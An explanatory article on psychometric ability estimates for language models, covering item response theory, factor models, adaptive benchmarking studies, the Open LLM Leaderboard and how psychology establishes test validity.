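# Whether ability estimates for language models have a psychological meaning

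## What a latent ability estimate is and what it leaves undefined

A latent ability estimate is a number that researchers infer from a test taker's pattern of right and wrong answers. In the 2020s researchers began to apply the methods of psychometrics, the field that builds and analyses tests of human abilities, to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers usually compare models by accuracy, the share of questions in a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that a model answers correctly. Psychometric studies also report an ability estimate, such as 1.3, on a scale that nobody observes directly.

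It is unclear what quantity an ability estimate of 1.3 measures. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) compares the situation with a mercury thermometer. The height of the column is only a score. People accept it as a measurement of temperature because physics explains how heat expands mercury. Researchers have plenty of scores for language models but mostly lack an explanation of that kind. Much of what an ability estimate leaves undefined follows from how researchers calculate it.

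### From answers to an ability

The calculation begins with a table that has one row for each language model and one column for each item, meaning a single question or task. A cell holds 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Truong and Koyejo call this table the response matrix and give the example of 100 models and 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The average of a row is the model's accuracy, but it leaves out which questions the model got right.

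Item response theory makes use of it. The name covers a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from the test taker's ability and the item's properties. The simplest is the one-parameter logistic model:

P(correct) = logistic(θ − b)

Here θ (theta) is the language model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when ability is two units higher. Psychometricians also call this the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published his book on it in 1960.

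The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which must be positive:

P(correct) = logistic(a(θ − b))

Discrimination, a, measures how sharply an item separates test takers whose abilities lie near its difficulty, b. As ability, θ, rises from b to one unit above b, the chance of success climbs from 50% to 88% on an item with a = 2, but only to 62% on an item with a = 0.5. Some researchers add a floor, c, for lucky guesses (about 0.25 when there are four options) and a ceiling, d, for items that even the strongest models sometimes miss. *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses all four parameters, so that P(correct) = c + (d − c) × logistic(a(θ − b)).

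Nobody knows θ, a or b in advance, but suppose first that the item parameters, a and b, are known. For any trial value of θ, the formula gives each of the language model's answers a probability, P if the answer is right and 1 − P if it is wrong. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes it largest. In practice a computer raises θ when the model has more right answers than the formula predicts and lowers it when the model has fewer, until the two numbers agree. Researchers estimate the item parameters from the same matrix, either together with the abilities or after averaging over an assumed bell-shaped distribution of abilities.

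Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate for a language model that answers everything correctly, because a larger θ always fits better. Many researchers therefore add a prior, a distribution describing which abilities are plausible before seeing any answers, usually a bell curve centred on zero. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models, then held the item parameters fixed and used a prior to estimate the abilities of other language models.

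### Equal accuracy, different abilities

Two models with the same accuracy can have different ability estimates. For example, a test has four items, all with difficulty 0. Items 1 and 2 have a discrimination of 2, and items 3 and 4 have a discrimination of 0.5. Model A solves only items 1 and 2, and Model B solves only items 3 and 4. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but Model A has the higher ability estimate because the items it solved have higher discrimination.

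| | Items 1 and 2 (a = 2) | Items 3 and 4 (a = 0.5) | Accuracy | θ by maximum likelihood | θ with a standard normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | both right | both wrong | 50% | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Model B | both wrong | both right | 50% | −0.86 | −0.51 |

In the two-parameter model, the estimate depends on the answers only through a weighted count, which is the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly. This count is 2 + 2 = 4 for Model A and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for Model B. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ at which the expected weighted count equals the observed one, which is 0.86 for Model A. The prior then moves both estimates about two-fifths of the way toward zero, though its effect would be slight on a benchmark with thousands of items.

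Under the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, both language models would receive a θ of 0. Truong and Koyejo prove more generally that if the Rasch model holds, the number of correct answers contains all the information in the data about ability. They conclude that analysts should check whether the Rasch model fits before trusting an aggregate accuracy.

When every language model answers the same items, an item's difficulty does not affect how much a correct answer counts in one- and two-parameter latent variable models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) is therefore slightly inaccurate in saying, as is common, that latent variable models let correct answers to harder items count for more. Difficulty does matter when language models answer different items, as in the adaptive procedure of Hofmann and colleagues, which gives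 stronger models harder questions.

Each item is weighted by its discrimination, which is high when success on the item goes together with success on the rest of the pool. If most of the pool is arithmetic, arithmetic items will tend to discriminate well and θ will lean towards arithmetic. The procedure finds whatever most of the items have in common, whether or not anyone can say what that is.

### An arbitrary scale

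Suppose a language model has ability θ = 1 and an item has difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1. The model's chance of answering correctly is logistic(a(θ − b)) = logistic(1), or 0.73. Multiplying abilities and difficulties by 10, adding 100, and dividing discriminations by 10 gives θ = 110, b = 100 and a = 0.1. The chance is now logistic(0.1 × 10), which is still 0.73. Rescaling a whole study this way leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so no amount of data can show that one scale is right and the other wrong.

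Analysts have to fix the scale by convention. Truong and Koyejo list the usual ways to set its zero point: make the abilities (or the difficulties) sum to zero, fix one item's difficulty as an anchor, or centre the prior on zero. Federiakin also fixes the size of the unit, by giving ability a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On that convention, an estimate of 1.3 means 1.3 standard deviations above the average of the language models in the sample, so it depends on which models are included. Truong and Koyejo point out that human populations have a known make-up, whereas the "population" of language models consists of whichever ones researchers decided to test. Suppose an analyst drops the weakest models, and the remaining ones average 0.8 on the old scale with a standard deviation of 0.6. The model's estimate then falls from 1.3 to 0.83, even though its answers haven't changed.

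Changing the scale does not affect the predicted probabilities, the order of the models, or the position of models relative to items. Zhou and colleagues report that the hardest benchmark items rarely have difficulties above 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 have abilities well above 3.0. The items are therefore too easy to tell the best models apart, and this would be true in any other units. But the figure of 3.0 alone does not show which trait the scale measures. Converting an ability of 1.3 to the scale used for human IQ scores, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, would give 119.5, but would not make it a measure of intelligence.

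### The factor model for whole benchmarks

Item response models need at least one parameter for every question, and large benchmarks often have more questions than there are language models to test. Federiakin gets round this by working with each model's average score on each benchmark. The counterpart of the two-parameter model for such scores is the linear factor model:

score of model m on benchmark p = μ_p + λ_p θ_m + ε_mp

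The intercept μ_p is the average score on the benchmark. It runs opposite to a difficulty parameter, since a higher value means an easier benchmark. The loading λ_p is how strongly the score depends on the factor θ, much like discrimination for a single item. The residual ε_mp is the part of the score that the intercept and the factor don't account for. Because accuracy is limited to values between 0 and 1, an analyst may first convert it to an unbounded scale with the inverse of the logistic function. Truong and Koyejo show that the Rasch model is itself a one-factor model, with a logistic curve instead of a straight line and the same loading for every item.

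The model uses a factor to explain the correlations between benchmarks. If ability and scores all have a variance of 1 and the residuals are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks must equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.6 imply a correlation of 0.54. The analyst finds the loadings that bring the implied correlations as close as possible to the observed ones, then computes each language model's factor score as a weighted sum of its benchmark results. Weights rise with the loading and fall with the residual variance, so the benchmark with a loading of 0.9 gets about five times the weight of the one with 0.6. A factor score therefore depends on which benchmarks the analyst included.

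The scale is still arbitrary, because doubling every θ and halving every loading leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Reversing the sign of both also leaves them unchanged, so analysts usually require positive loadings. Analysts can also fit two or more factors at once, which yields several unnamed quantities instead of one.

### Local independence

Both kinds of model rest on an assumption that carries most of the weight in any attempt to interpret θ. Multiplying the probabilities of separate answers, as the likelihood does, is legitimate only under local independence: among test takers of the same ability, a right answer to one item does not change the chance of a right answer to another. In symbols, with u₁ to uₙ standing for the answers to n items,

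P(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ | θ) = P(u₁ | θ) × P(u₂ | θ) × … × P(uₙ | θ)

If 70% of a group of equally able language models answer item 1 correctly and 70% answer item 2 correctly, then under local independence 49% should get both right and 9% should get both wrong. If the real figures are 60% and 20%, something other than θ is making the answers to the two items correlated. Perhaps both questions refer to the same passage, or some of the models saw both during training. Defining probabilities over a group also lets them apply to a model whose answers don't vary. Truong and Koyejo note that a language model often gives the same answer every time when its developers switch off random sampling. For such a model, a 70% chance of success can still mean that 70% of equally able models succeed.

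In the factor model, the same assumption is that residuals do not correlate across benchmarks. Federiakin argues that if they do correlate, the benchmarks share something beyond the factor, and identifying it requires examining their content. Psychometricians have several tests for such leftover associations.

Local independence also gives θ its only definition in these models, as the quantity that, when held constant, makes the associations among items disappear. A single mental capacity could fit that definition, but so could other things that vary between language models.

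### Three ways an estimate can lack psychological meaning

Critics who call ability estimates uninterpretable may have any of three shortcomings in mind. Distinguishing them helps because fixing one may not fix the others.

In many studies, the researchers don't state a construct, meaning the attribute the test is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues estimate one ability, θ, for each language model from 41,871 items in 11 benchmarks, which range from programming to factual questions in Chinese. They call it "model-ability" and use it mainly to judge the quality of the benchmarks, so they may not need to define it further. Hofmann and colleagues also use θ, but they estimate a separate ability for each of six benchmarks, after finding that a single ability for all six worked less well. An ability of 1.3 in one of these studies has no fixed relation to an ability of 1.3 in the other, even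 apart from any difference in units.

In other work, researchers name a construct but offer little evidence that the number measures it. Most benchmarks come with a label such as "commonsense reasoning", and Truong and Koyejo explain what more is needed to justify a claim about ability. Suppose a model answers 47 of 60 questions correctly and an analyst claims that its ability is 2.3. This claim needs a warrant, namely that the test measures the ability in question and that the scoring properly converts answers into an estimate of it. The warrant needs backing, such as items written by experts or estimates that stay stable across different subsets of items. Truong and Koyejo follow the Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Psychologists discuss the evidence for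 such interpretations as construct validity. Federiakin considers the properties that most benchmarks target vaguer and less rigorously defined than the traits social scientists study in people.

An estimate can also lack meaning because it contains no information about how a model produces its answers. Two language models might reach the same θ on a set of arithmetic problems, one by carrying out the steps and the other by recalling worked solutions from its training text. The formulas have no term for that difference, even when they fit the data well. Truong and Koyejo describe three readings of the claim that GPT-4 has a reasoning ability of 2.3 logits (the logit is the unit of the logistic scale). The number could be GPT-4's average result over many hypothetical repetitions of the test, a measure of an underlying capacity that generates its answers, or a convenient summary of many connected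 skills with no single ability behind them. These readings differ on what exists, and the data often can't show which is correct.

Naming the construct fixes only the first shortcoming. Evidence about how models reach their answers, when researchers can get it, bears on the other two, because an arithmetic test that models pass by recalling answers is a poor measure of arithmetic.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

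Much of the data for this kind of research comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, ran from 2023 to 2025. Hugging Face tested every model on the same questions in the same set-up. It published the benchmark scores and, according to its documentation, each model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can therefore fit factor models to the scores and item response models to the individual answers. The leaderboard's two versions had no benchmarks in common.

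| Version | Benchmark | What the questions ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARC | Grade-school science |
| 1 | HellaSwag | Commonsense inference about everyday situations |
| 1 | MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects, from mathematics to US foreign policy |
| 1 | TruthfulQA | Correct answers where popular misconceptions mislead people |
| 1 | WinoGrande | Commonsense reasoning from the context of a sentence |
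| 1 | GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics problems |
| 2 | IFEval | Obedience to explicit instructions, such as using a given word a set number of times |
| 2 | BBH | 23 hard tasks, including logic, multistep arithmetic and sarcasm detection |
| 2 | MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a collection from high-school competitions |
| 2 | GPQA | Expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
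| 2 | MuSR | Murder mysteries and other puzzles in narratives of about 1,000 words |
| 2 | MMLU-Pro | A harder revision of MMLU with ten answer options in place of four |

Hugging Face introduced the second version in June 2024. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why. Models had reached the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some newer models showed signs of having trained on test questions or very similar ones, especially those of GSM8K and TruthfulQA. There were also errors. The GSM8K set-up treated a colon as the end of an answer, which penalised wordy models, and several models that had scored 0 there later did well on MATH Level 5. In an ability estimate based on the old scores, this error would have appeared as a lack of ability.

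The second version also corrected for guessing. On a benchmark with four options, where random answers earn 25 points out of 100, a raw score of 25 becomes 0, 40 becomes 20, and 100 stays at 100. Analysts who use these data have to choose between raw and corrected scores.

The entries were almost all open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. By the time of the change, Hugging Face had evaluated more than 7,500 of them. Some had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of further training or merging with other models. When a study based on these entries sets average ability to zero, the average comes from this population, from which researchers have drawn quite different samples. Federiakin used benchmark scores for 3,792 models from the first version and 1,543 from the second. Truong and Koyejo used the answers of 4,416 models to 21,176 questions from the second, a matrix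 of more than 93 million cells. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models from the first version, excluding any that had received further training after the initial stage.

The leaderboard no longer accepts models. In March 2025 burtenshaw, a contributor to Hugging Face's site, announced that it was "completed, retired", and the company's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as an archived project with over 11,000 models. The results remain online, but they cover open-weight models up to early 2025, so they leave out all later models and nearly all closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

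## Why ability estimates are used without a definition of the ability

Researchers usually estimate a language model's θ for a practical purpose, such as ranking models, shortening a benchmark or following progress during training. They can often do these things without knowing what θ stands for.

An ability estimate has several advantages over plain accuracy. It weights items by their discrimination and comes with a standard error, which indicates how far the estimate is likely to be off. Calibration places all items on one scale, so researchers can compare models that answered different questions. They can also predict answers to questions a model has not yet answered.

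### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing, which comes from educational testing, combines these advantages by choosing each question in the light of the previous answers. It has five steps:

1. Researchers calibrate the items by fitting an item response model to the answers of many language models. They then keep the item parameters fixed.
2. A new language model starts with a provisional θ, often 0.
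3. The program calculates how informative each unused item would be at the current θ and asks one of the most informative.
4. It re-estimates θ from all the answers so far.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the standard error is small enough or the question budget runs out.

The third step uses Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer is expected to narrow down θ. For the two-parameter model it is

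I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of a correct answer at the current θ. The formula compares a signal with noise. The signal is how fast the chance of success changes with ability, which is aP(1 − P). The noise is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer, P(1 − P). Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives a²P(1 − P). For a given discrimination, information is highest when P is 50%, because an answer that the program could have predicted adds little.

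Suppose the program has to choose between two items:

| | Item X (a = 1, b = 1) | Item Y (a = 2, b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at θ = 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Information at θ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Chance of success at θ = 2.5 | 82% | 27% |
| Information at θ = 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

At θ = 1, an adaptive test should give the model item X, even though item Y has twice the discrimination, because the model would almost certainly fail item Y. At θ = 2.5, the test should give item Y.

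The standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items that each contribute 0.25 give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2. Items with a = 2 and a difficulty equal to θ contribute 1 each, so 25 of them give the same precision.

Because information depends on the square of discrimination, the program rarely picks items that discriminate poorly. Many of these items are faulty, so the program avoids many faulty items without using their content. Hofmann and colleagues checked this on MMLU, using a list of questions with known labelling errors. Tests of 100 random questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 in adaptive tests of the same length.

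### Predicting rank on a second benchmark

Hofmann and colleagues call their version of adaptive testing Fluid Benchmarking. They designed it for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text and developers test it repeatedly. They tested six models on the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, using between 61 and 94 copies of each model saved at different points in training.

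They call θ "ability" and regard a benchmark as a measure of an underlying capability, but they describe the capabilities only with short labels: "knowledge and reasoning" for ARC and MMLU, and "commonsense reasoning" for HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They test validity by checking whether a model's estimated rank on one benchmark of a pair matches its rank by accuracy on the other. The table gives the average distance between the two ranks, so lower is better.

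| Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| θ from random items | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| θ from adaptively chosen items | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing accuracy with θ, and choosing questions adaptively helps most when the test is short. Accuracy on the complete benchmarks gave a distance of 9.1, so 50 well-chosen questions did slightly better than the full set.

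Choosing items adaptively reduced fluctuation between saved copies of a model more than replacing accuracy with θ did. With 50 items, a measure of fluctuation during training was 19.1 for accuracy, 15.7 for θ estimated from random items, and 6.5 for θ estimated from adaptively chosen items. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions showed no clear upward trend, while the adaptive estimate kept rising. A developer deciding whether to continue training can use the rising estimate without a theory of common sense.

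The number of questions can also vary. In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

### Recovering a full result from a few questions

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, applied the same idea to finished models. Their system, ATLAS, uses the three-parameter model, which includes a floor for lucky guesses. They calibrated it on 3,467 to 4,680 leaderboard models, depending on the benchmark, and tested it on several hundred others. ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative, to avoid overusing the same ones. It gives each model between 30 and 500 questions and stops when the standard error reaches a chosen limit.

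Li and colleagues call θ "latent ability" and recommend it as the main indicator of a model's capability, but they don't define it. They check it mainly against the θ estimated from all the questions in the same bank. They also use it to reconstruct accuracy on the full bank, by combining the observed answers with predicted chances of success on the remaining questions. If a model gets 30 of 50 questions right and its predicted chance of success on the other 950 averages 64%, the reconstructed accuracy is (30 + 608)/1,000, or 63.8%.

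The table shows average errors for ATLAS with a standard-error limit of 0.1, and for 100 random questions.

| Benchmark | Questions in bank | Questions ATLAS asked | Error in θ, ATLAS | Error in θ, random | Error in accuracy, ATLAS | Error in accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
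| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 points | 2.6 points |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

ATLAS comes closer to the full-bank θ than 100 random questions do on four of the five benchmarks and ties on GSM8K, always with fewer than 100 questions. At reconstructing accuracy, it is about level with the random questions on four benchmarks and clearly worse on GSM8K. ATLAS does save questions, but the main comparison is between a short test and a longer version of the same test. The two would agree just as well if the full bank measured familiarity with the test format.

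The standard errors also look too small. Estimates with a standard error of 0.1 should be about 0.08 from the true value on average, but on three benchmarks they are around 0.15 away. Part of the gap comes from using different estimation methods for the short and full tests. When Li and colleagues used the same method for both, the error fell to 0.087 on HellaSwag but stayed near 0.14 on WinoGrande and GSM8K. A standard error calculated from Fisher information assumes that the item parameters are correct and that the statistical model fits, so it leaves out errors caused by wrong parameters or poor fit.

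Li and colleagues also repeatedly split each benchmark into random halves and ranked the models on each half. The two rankings agreed slightly better for θ than for accuracy. The correlation on WinoGrande was 0.981 for θ and 0.943 for accuracy, and the gains were smaller on the other benchmarks. Rankings on related tests also agreed better for θ. The rank correlation between GSM8K and the elementary mathematics questions in MMLU was 0.738 for θ and 0.504 for accuracy, and the correlation between college and high-school chemistry was 0.904 for θ and 0.439 for accuracy. These results are the study's strongest evidence that θ captures something beyond one set of questions.

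### Predicting single answers

Zhou and colleagues test θ on individual answers. Their method, PSN-IRT, replaces the usual fitting procedure with two small neural networks. One takes the identity of a language model and produces θ. The other takes the identity of a question and produces the question's discrimination, difficulty, floor and ceiling. The four-parameter formula turns these five numbers into the chance that the model answers the question correctly. Training adjusts both networks to bring the predicted chances closer to the observed answers.

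The data came from 12 language models, including four deliberately weak ones. Zhou and colleagues trained the networks on 60% of the answers, used 20% to decide when to stop training, and kept 20% for testing. PSN-IRT correctly predicted whether a model would get a question right in 80.0% of cases, compared with 71% to 72% for conventional ways of fitting the same formula and 79.7% for an earlier neural method. The networks receive only an arbitrary code for each question. Replacing the code with a numerical representation of the question's text lowered the accuracy to 78.1%. For this kind of prediction, the pattern of past answers was more useful than information about the questions' content.

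The other checks involve very few models. Zhou and colleagues ranked 12 models on each half of the test data and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. PSN-IRT scored 1.00 and most rival methods scored 0.97. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, so the difference comes from one pair that the two halves ordered differently.

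Zhou and colleagues also compared rankings with human preferences from two public sites where people judge models' answers. Without the weak models, τ was 0.24 when they used all the questions and 0.90 when they used the 1,000 with the most Fisher information. These values fit a comparison of seven models in which the number of correctly ordered pairs rose from 13 to 20 out of 21. With the weak models included, τ rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. The result is encouraging for the method of choosing questions, but seven models are too few to establish that it works. The result also doesn't show what their term "model-ability" refers to, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or length as well as its correctness.

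### The argument that a compact summary is enough

Federiakin defends using latent variables even when nobody can say clearly what they are. The traditional view treats a latent variable as the cause of the answers, but network psychometrics, a newer approach, explains correlations among answers by direct links between them, with no hidden cause. Federiakin concludes that researchers should regard latent variables as convenient, compact representations of data.

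He supports this with two analogies from computer science. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. A factor model does much the same with benchmark results. The factor score is the compressed version, and the loadings and intercepts turn it back into predicted scores. Collaborative filtering, which is behind many film recommendations, estimates numbers for viewers and films from past ratings, much as item response theory estimates numbers for test takers and items. These numbers can produce good recommendations even if nobody has a theory of the viewer's taste.

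Federiakin also values latent variables for removing noise. An average over benchmarks mixes what they share with what is specific to each. A factor score mainly reflects what they share, which he considers a more robust basis for ranking. He admits that the factor is hard to interpret because what most benchmarks measure is only vaguely defined. He writes that this would be a critical problem in psychology but is "a common and convenient practice in computer science".

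Plain accuracy is no better defined than the ability estimate θ. Averaging six benchmarks also gives one number for a mixture of tasks, and equal weights have no more basis in theory than estimated ones. If θ predicts rankings better, its lack of a definition is no reason to go back to accuracy. A definition would not improve the predictions either, because it does not appear in the formulas. Calling θ "reasoning" changes none of the estimates or predicted answers. Users can also check the predictions against results even if they never agree on what reasoning is.

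This is a good defence of ranking and prediction, provided that the new cases resemble the ones used for calibration.

### How far the predictions carry

The language models being tested also have to resemble those used for calibration. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested ATLAS on 322 later ones. The average error in θ was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they divided the models at random, which is still usable. Hofmann and colleagues point out a more basic problem with larger jumps in ability. If no model in the calibration data solved a group of questions, researchers can't tell from the data which of them are harder, and all of them receive the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model soon reaches those questions, and the test can't estimate its ability precisely. Researchers therefore need to recalibrate as models improve.

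Ability estimates also depend on the testing procedure. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, compared MMLU results for 22 models that appeared both on the Open LLM Leaderboard and in HELM, a collection of evaluations from Stanford University. The HELM data recorded whether the model's answer was right. For the leaderboard, they used the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 60% scores 0.6 on this measure, but normally 1 in HELM. Abilities estimated from HELM tended to be higher. When Takayama and Shimizu counted the most probable option as the model's answer, average accuracy on the leaderboard came much closer to HELM's, although differences remained for individual models and subjects.

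They define ability as performance within one benchmark domain and one evaluation procedure, and warn against reading it as general intelligence or reasoning competence. They also fit a separate scale for each MMLU subject, so abilities in different subjects are not comparable. This narrow definition is enough for the uses that the defence covers, such as predicting a model's full HellaSwag score from a short test or ranking similar models on GSM8K.

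### Claims that need a construct

A model with a high θ on GSM8K should do well on more GSM8K questions, whether it earned that θ by working through the steps or by recalling similar problems. A claim that the model can reason also implies that it will do well on problems with an unfamiliar structure. Only a model that works through the steps should succeed on those, and θ does not show whether a model works that way.

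Researchers can measure how well θ predicts performance on other tasks, and such prediction can work without a construct. Hofmann and colleagues and Li and colleagues do this, but they report predictions only between benchmarks that they expect to agree. That choice already relies on a rough idea of what the benchmarks measure, such as the judgement that HellaSwag and WinoGrande both require common sense. If θ from HellaSwag predicted chemistry results just as well, its agreement with WinoGrande would not be evidence of common sense in particular.

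A correlation between unlike tasks can also fail to hold. Hofmann and colleagues found an example when they used a single θ for all six benchmarks. Amber-6.7B's performance on TruthfulQA got worse during pretraining, but its ability estimate from the single-θ model rose. The fitted model gave more weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend, so the estimate did not reflect the decline in truthfulness. The researchers judged this a substantial loss of validity.

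The Amber case also weakens the argument about noise. The residual variation in a one-factor model may include a distinct ability or tendency as well as random error. An analyst has to know what the test is for before deciding whether to discard that variation. Differences in truthfulness are noise in a ranking of general performance, but they are the main result for someone who wants a truthful model.

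The same difficulty arises within a single subject. Takayama and Shimizu found that 121 of the 270 questions in the high-school mathematics part of MMLU had zero discrimination and therefore no influence on θ. Some of these questions may be badly written, and others may be sound but too hard for nearly all of the models in the sample. Dropping them does little harm if the aim is to rank those models, but measuring knowledge of high-school mathematics requires someone to read the questions and decide whether they belong in the test.

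## How psychology and education establish what a test measures

To decide whether a question belongs in a test of high-school mathematics, test designers must state what the test should measure. Psychologists and educators have rules for making and supporting such statements. The most influential rules in the United States are in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Psychological Association publishes with the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The latest edition dates from 2014. The three organisations have appointed a committee to revise it, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). In 2026, AERA and NCME were still asking their members for comments.

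### What the Standards require

The Standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use, rather than as a property of the test itself. For example, a school might use one mathematics test both to place students in courses and to judge their teachers. Evidence that the test places students well does not justify judging teachers by it.

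Developers therefore have to state how they intend people to interpret and use the scores. They must describe the construct and the population of test takers, support the intended interpretation with reasons and evidence, and warn users about likely interpretations that nobody has checked. Anyone who puts the scores to a new use has to justify it.

Interpreting a test score usually involves several claims. Suppose a school uses a mathematics test to decide who is ready for an advanced course. The school assumes that the course requires certain skills, that the test covers them, that a different set of questions would give similar scores, that weak writing doesn't lower scores, and that high scorers do better in the course. Each claim needs its own evidence, because strong evidence that the test covers the right skills doesn't make up for a lack of evidence that high scorers do better.

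A test can go wrong by leaving out part of what it is meant to measure or by measuring something else as well. A reading test that omits a common type of text has what psychometricians call construct underrepresentation. If scores also depend on whether readers already know the subject of the passages, the test has construct-irrelevant variance.

The Standards list five kinds of evidence. The table applies each to a θ estimated from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems.

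| Kind of evidence | Question about a human test | Question about θ from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | Do the questions cover the construct? | Do the problems cover the range of grade-school mathematics? |
| Response processes | Do test takers reason about the material, or follow a procedure that works only on these questions? | Does the model work through the steps, or recall similar solutions? |
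| Internal structure | Are the items related to each other as the construct implies? | Does a single θ account for the associations among the problems? |
| Relations to other variables | Do scores agree with other measures of the construct, agree less with measures of different constructs, and predict relevant outcomes? | Does θ agree more closely with other mathematics tests than with tests of factual knowledge? |
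| Consequences | Does testing bring the promised benefits, and do any harms come from a flaw in the test? | Do schools that choose a tutoring model by its θ get better tutoring? |

Developers do not always need all five kinds of evidence. To support a claim that θ predicts a model's score on the full benchmark, they need only compare predictions with results, as Li and colleagues do. Researchers who leave θ undefined can therefore meet the Standards, as long as they say they intend only to predict scores. Evidence about response processes is also unnecessary if the construct concerns only whether answers are correct, but it becomes important once someone describes the test as a measure of mathematical reasoning.

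Including uses in the definition of validity is controversial. Critics want to separate what a score means from whether people should act on it. For example, a school district might test children's readiness for kindergarten and turn away the low scorers. Even if the scores accurately predict which children will cope with kindergarten tasks, turning away the low scorers could be a mistake if they would gain the most from attending. Shepard (2016) defends including uses because developers design tests for particular purposes, so research should establish whether a test is adequate for its purpose.

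### Evidence-centred design

One prominent way to meet the Standards is evidence-centred design, in which developers plan from the start what evidence would justify a conclusion about a test taker. Federiakin describes its aim as eliminating alternative explanations for that conclusion, and uses science literacy as his example. Developers of a science literacy test for 15-year-olds might proceed as follows:

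1. They define the construct. They might choose "the ability to judge whether evidence supports a scientific claim", and exclude advanced mathematics and memory for scientific facts.
2. They decide what behaviour would show it. A student with this ability should notice, for example, when a study has no comparison group.
3. They write items that call for this behaviour. One item might describe a farmer whose wheat grew 20% taller in the year he changed fertiliser, and ask what else could explain the difference. A good answer would mention the weather. Other items would put the same flaw into reports about medicines or road safety.
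4. They rule out rival explanations of the scores.

The fourth step takes the most research. If student A scores lower than student B, the developers have to show that the difference reflects science literacy as they defined it and not mathematical ability or general intelligence. They also have to show that the difference is larger than random error would produce and isn't caused by irrelevant differences in the students' backgrounds. For instance, they could rewrite the items in simpler language. If student A then scored as high as student B, the original items were partly measuring reading ability.

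*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) mentions a real case of such a rival explanation, in a test of how well students interpret data. An analysis of the test's items showed that scores depended strongly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question was about.

The rival explanations for a correct answer are different for language models. A 15-year-old has probably never seen the question about the wheat, but a language model may have trained on it, or on thousands of exercises about missing comparison groups. So a check that rules out memorised answers for students does not rule them out for models.

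### Cronbach and Meehl's network of relations

Cronbach and Meehl wrote about tests that have no accepted measure to check them against. An employer can compare an aptitude test with later job performance, but nobody has a perfect measure of anxiety to compare with a new anxiety test. They proposed that a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Learning more about anxiety then means adding laws to its network or making the existing ones more precise.

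They illustrate this with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation is enough to predict sweaty palms but not to call X a measure of proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. In further studies, X correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fellow students, 0.55 with how far painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation. Anxiety becomes a well-supported interpretation if the theory of anxiety predicts the observed correlations and no others.

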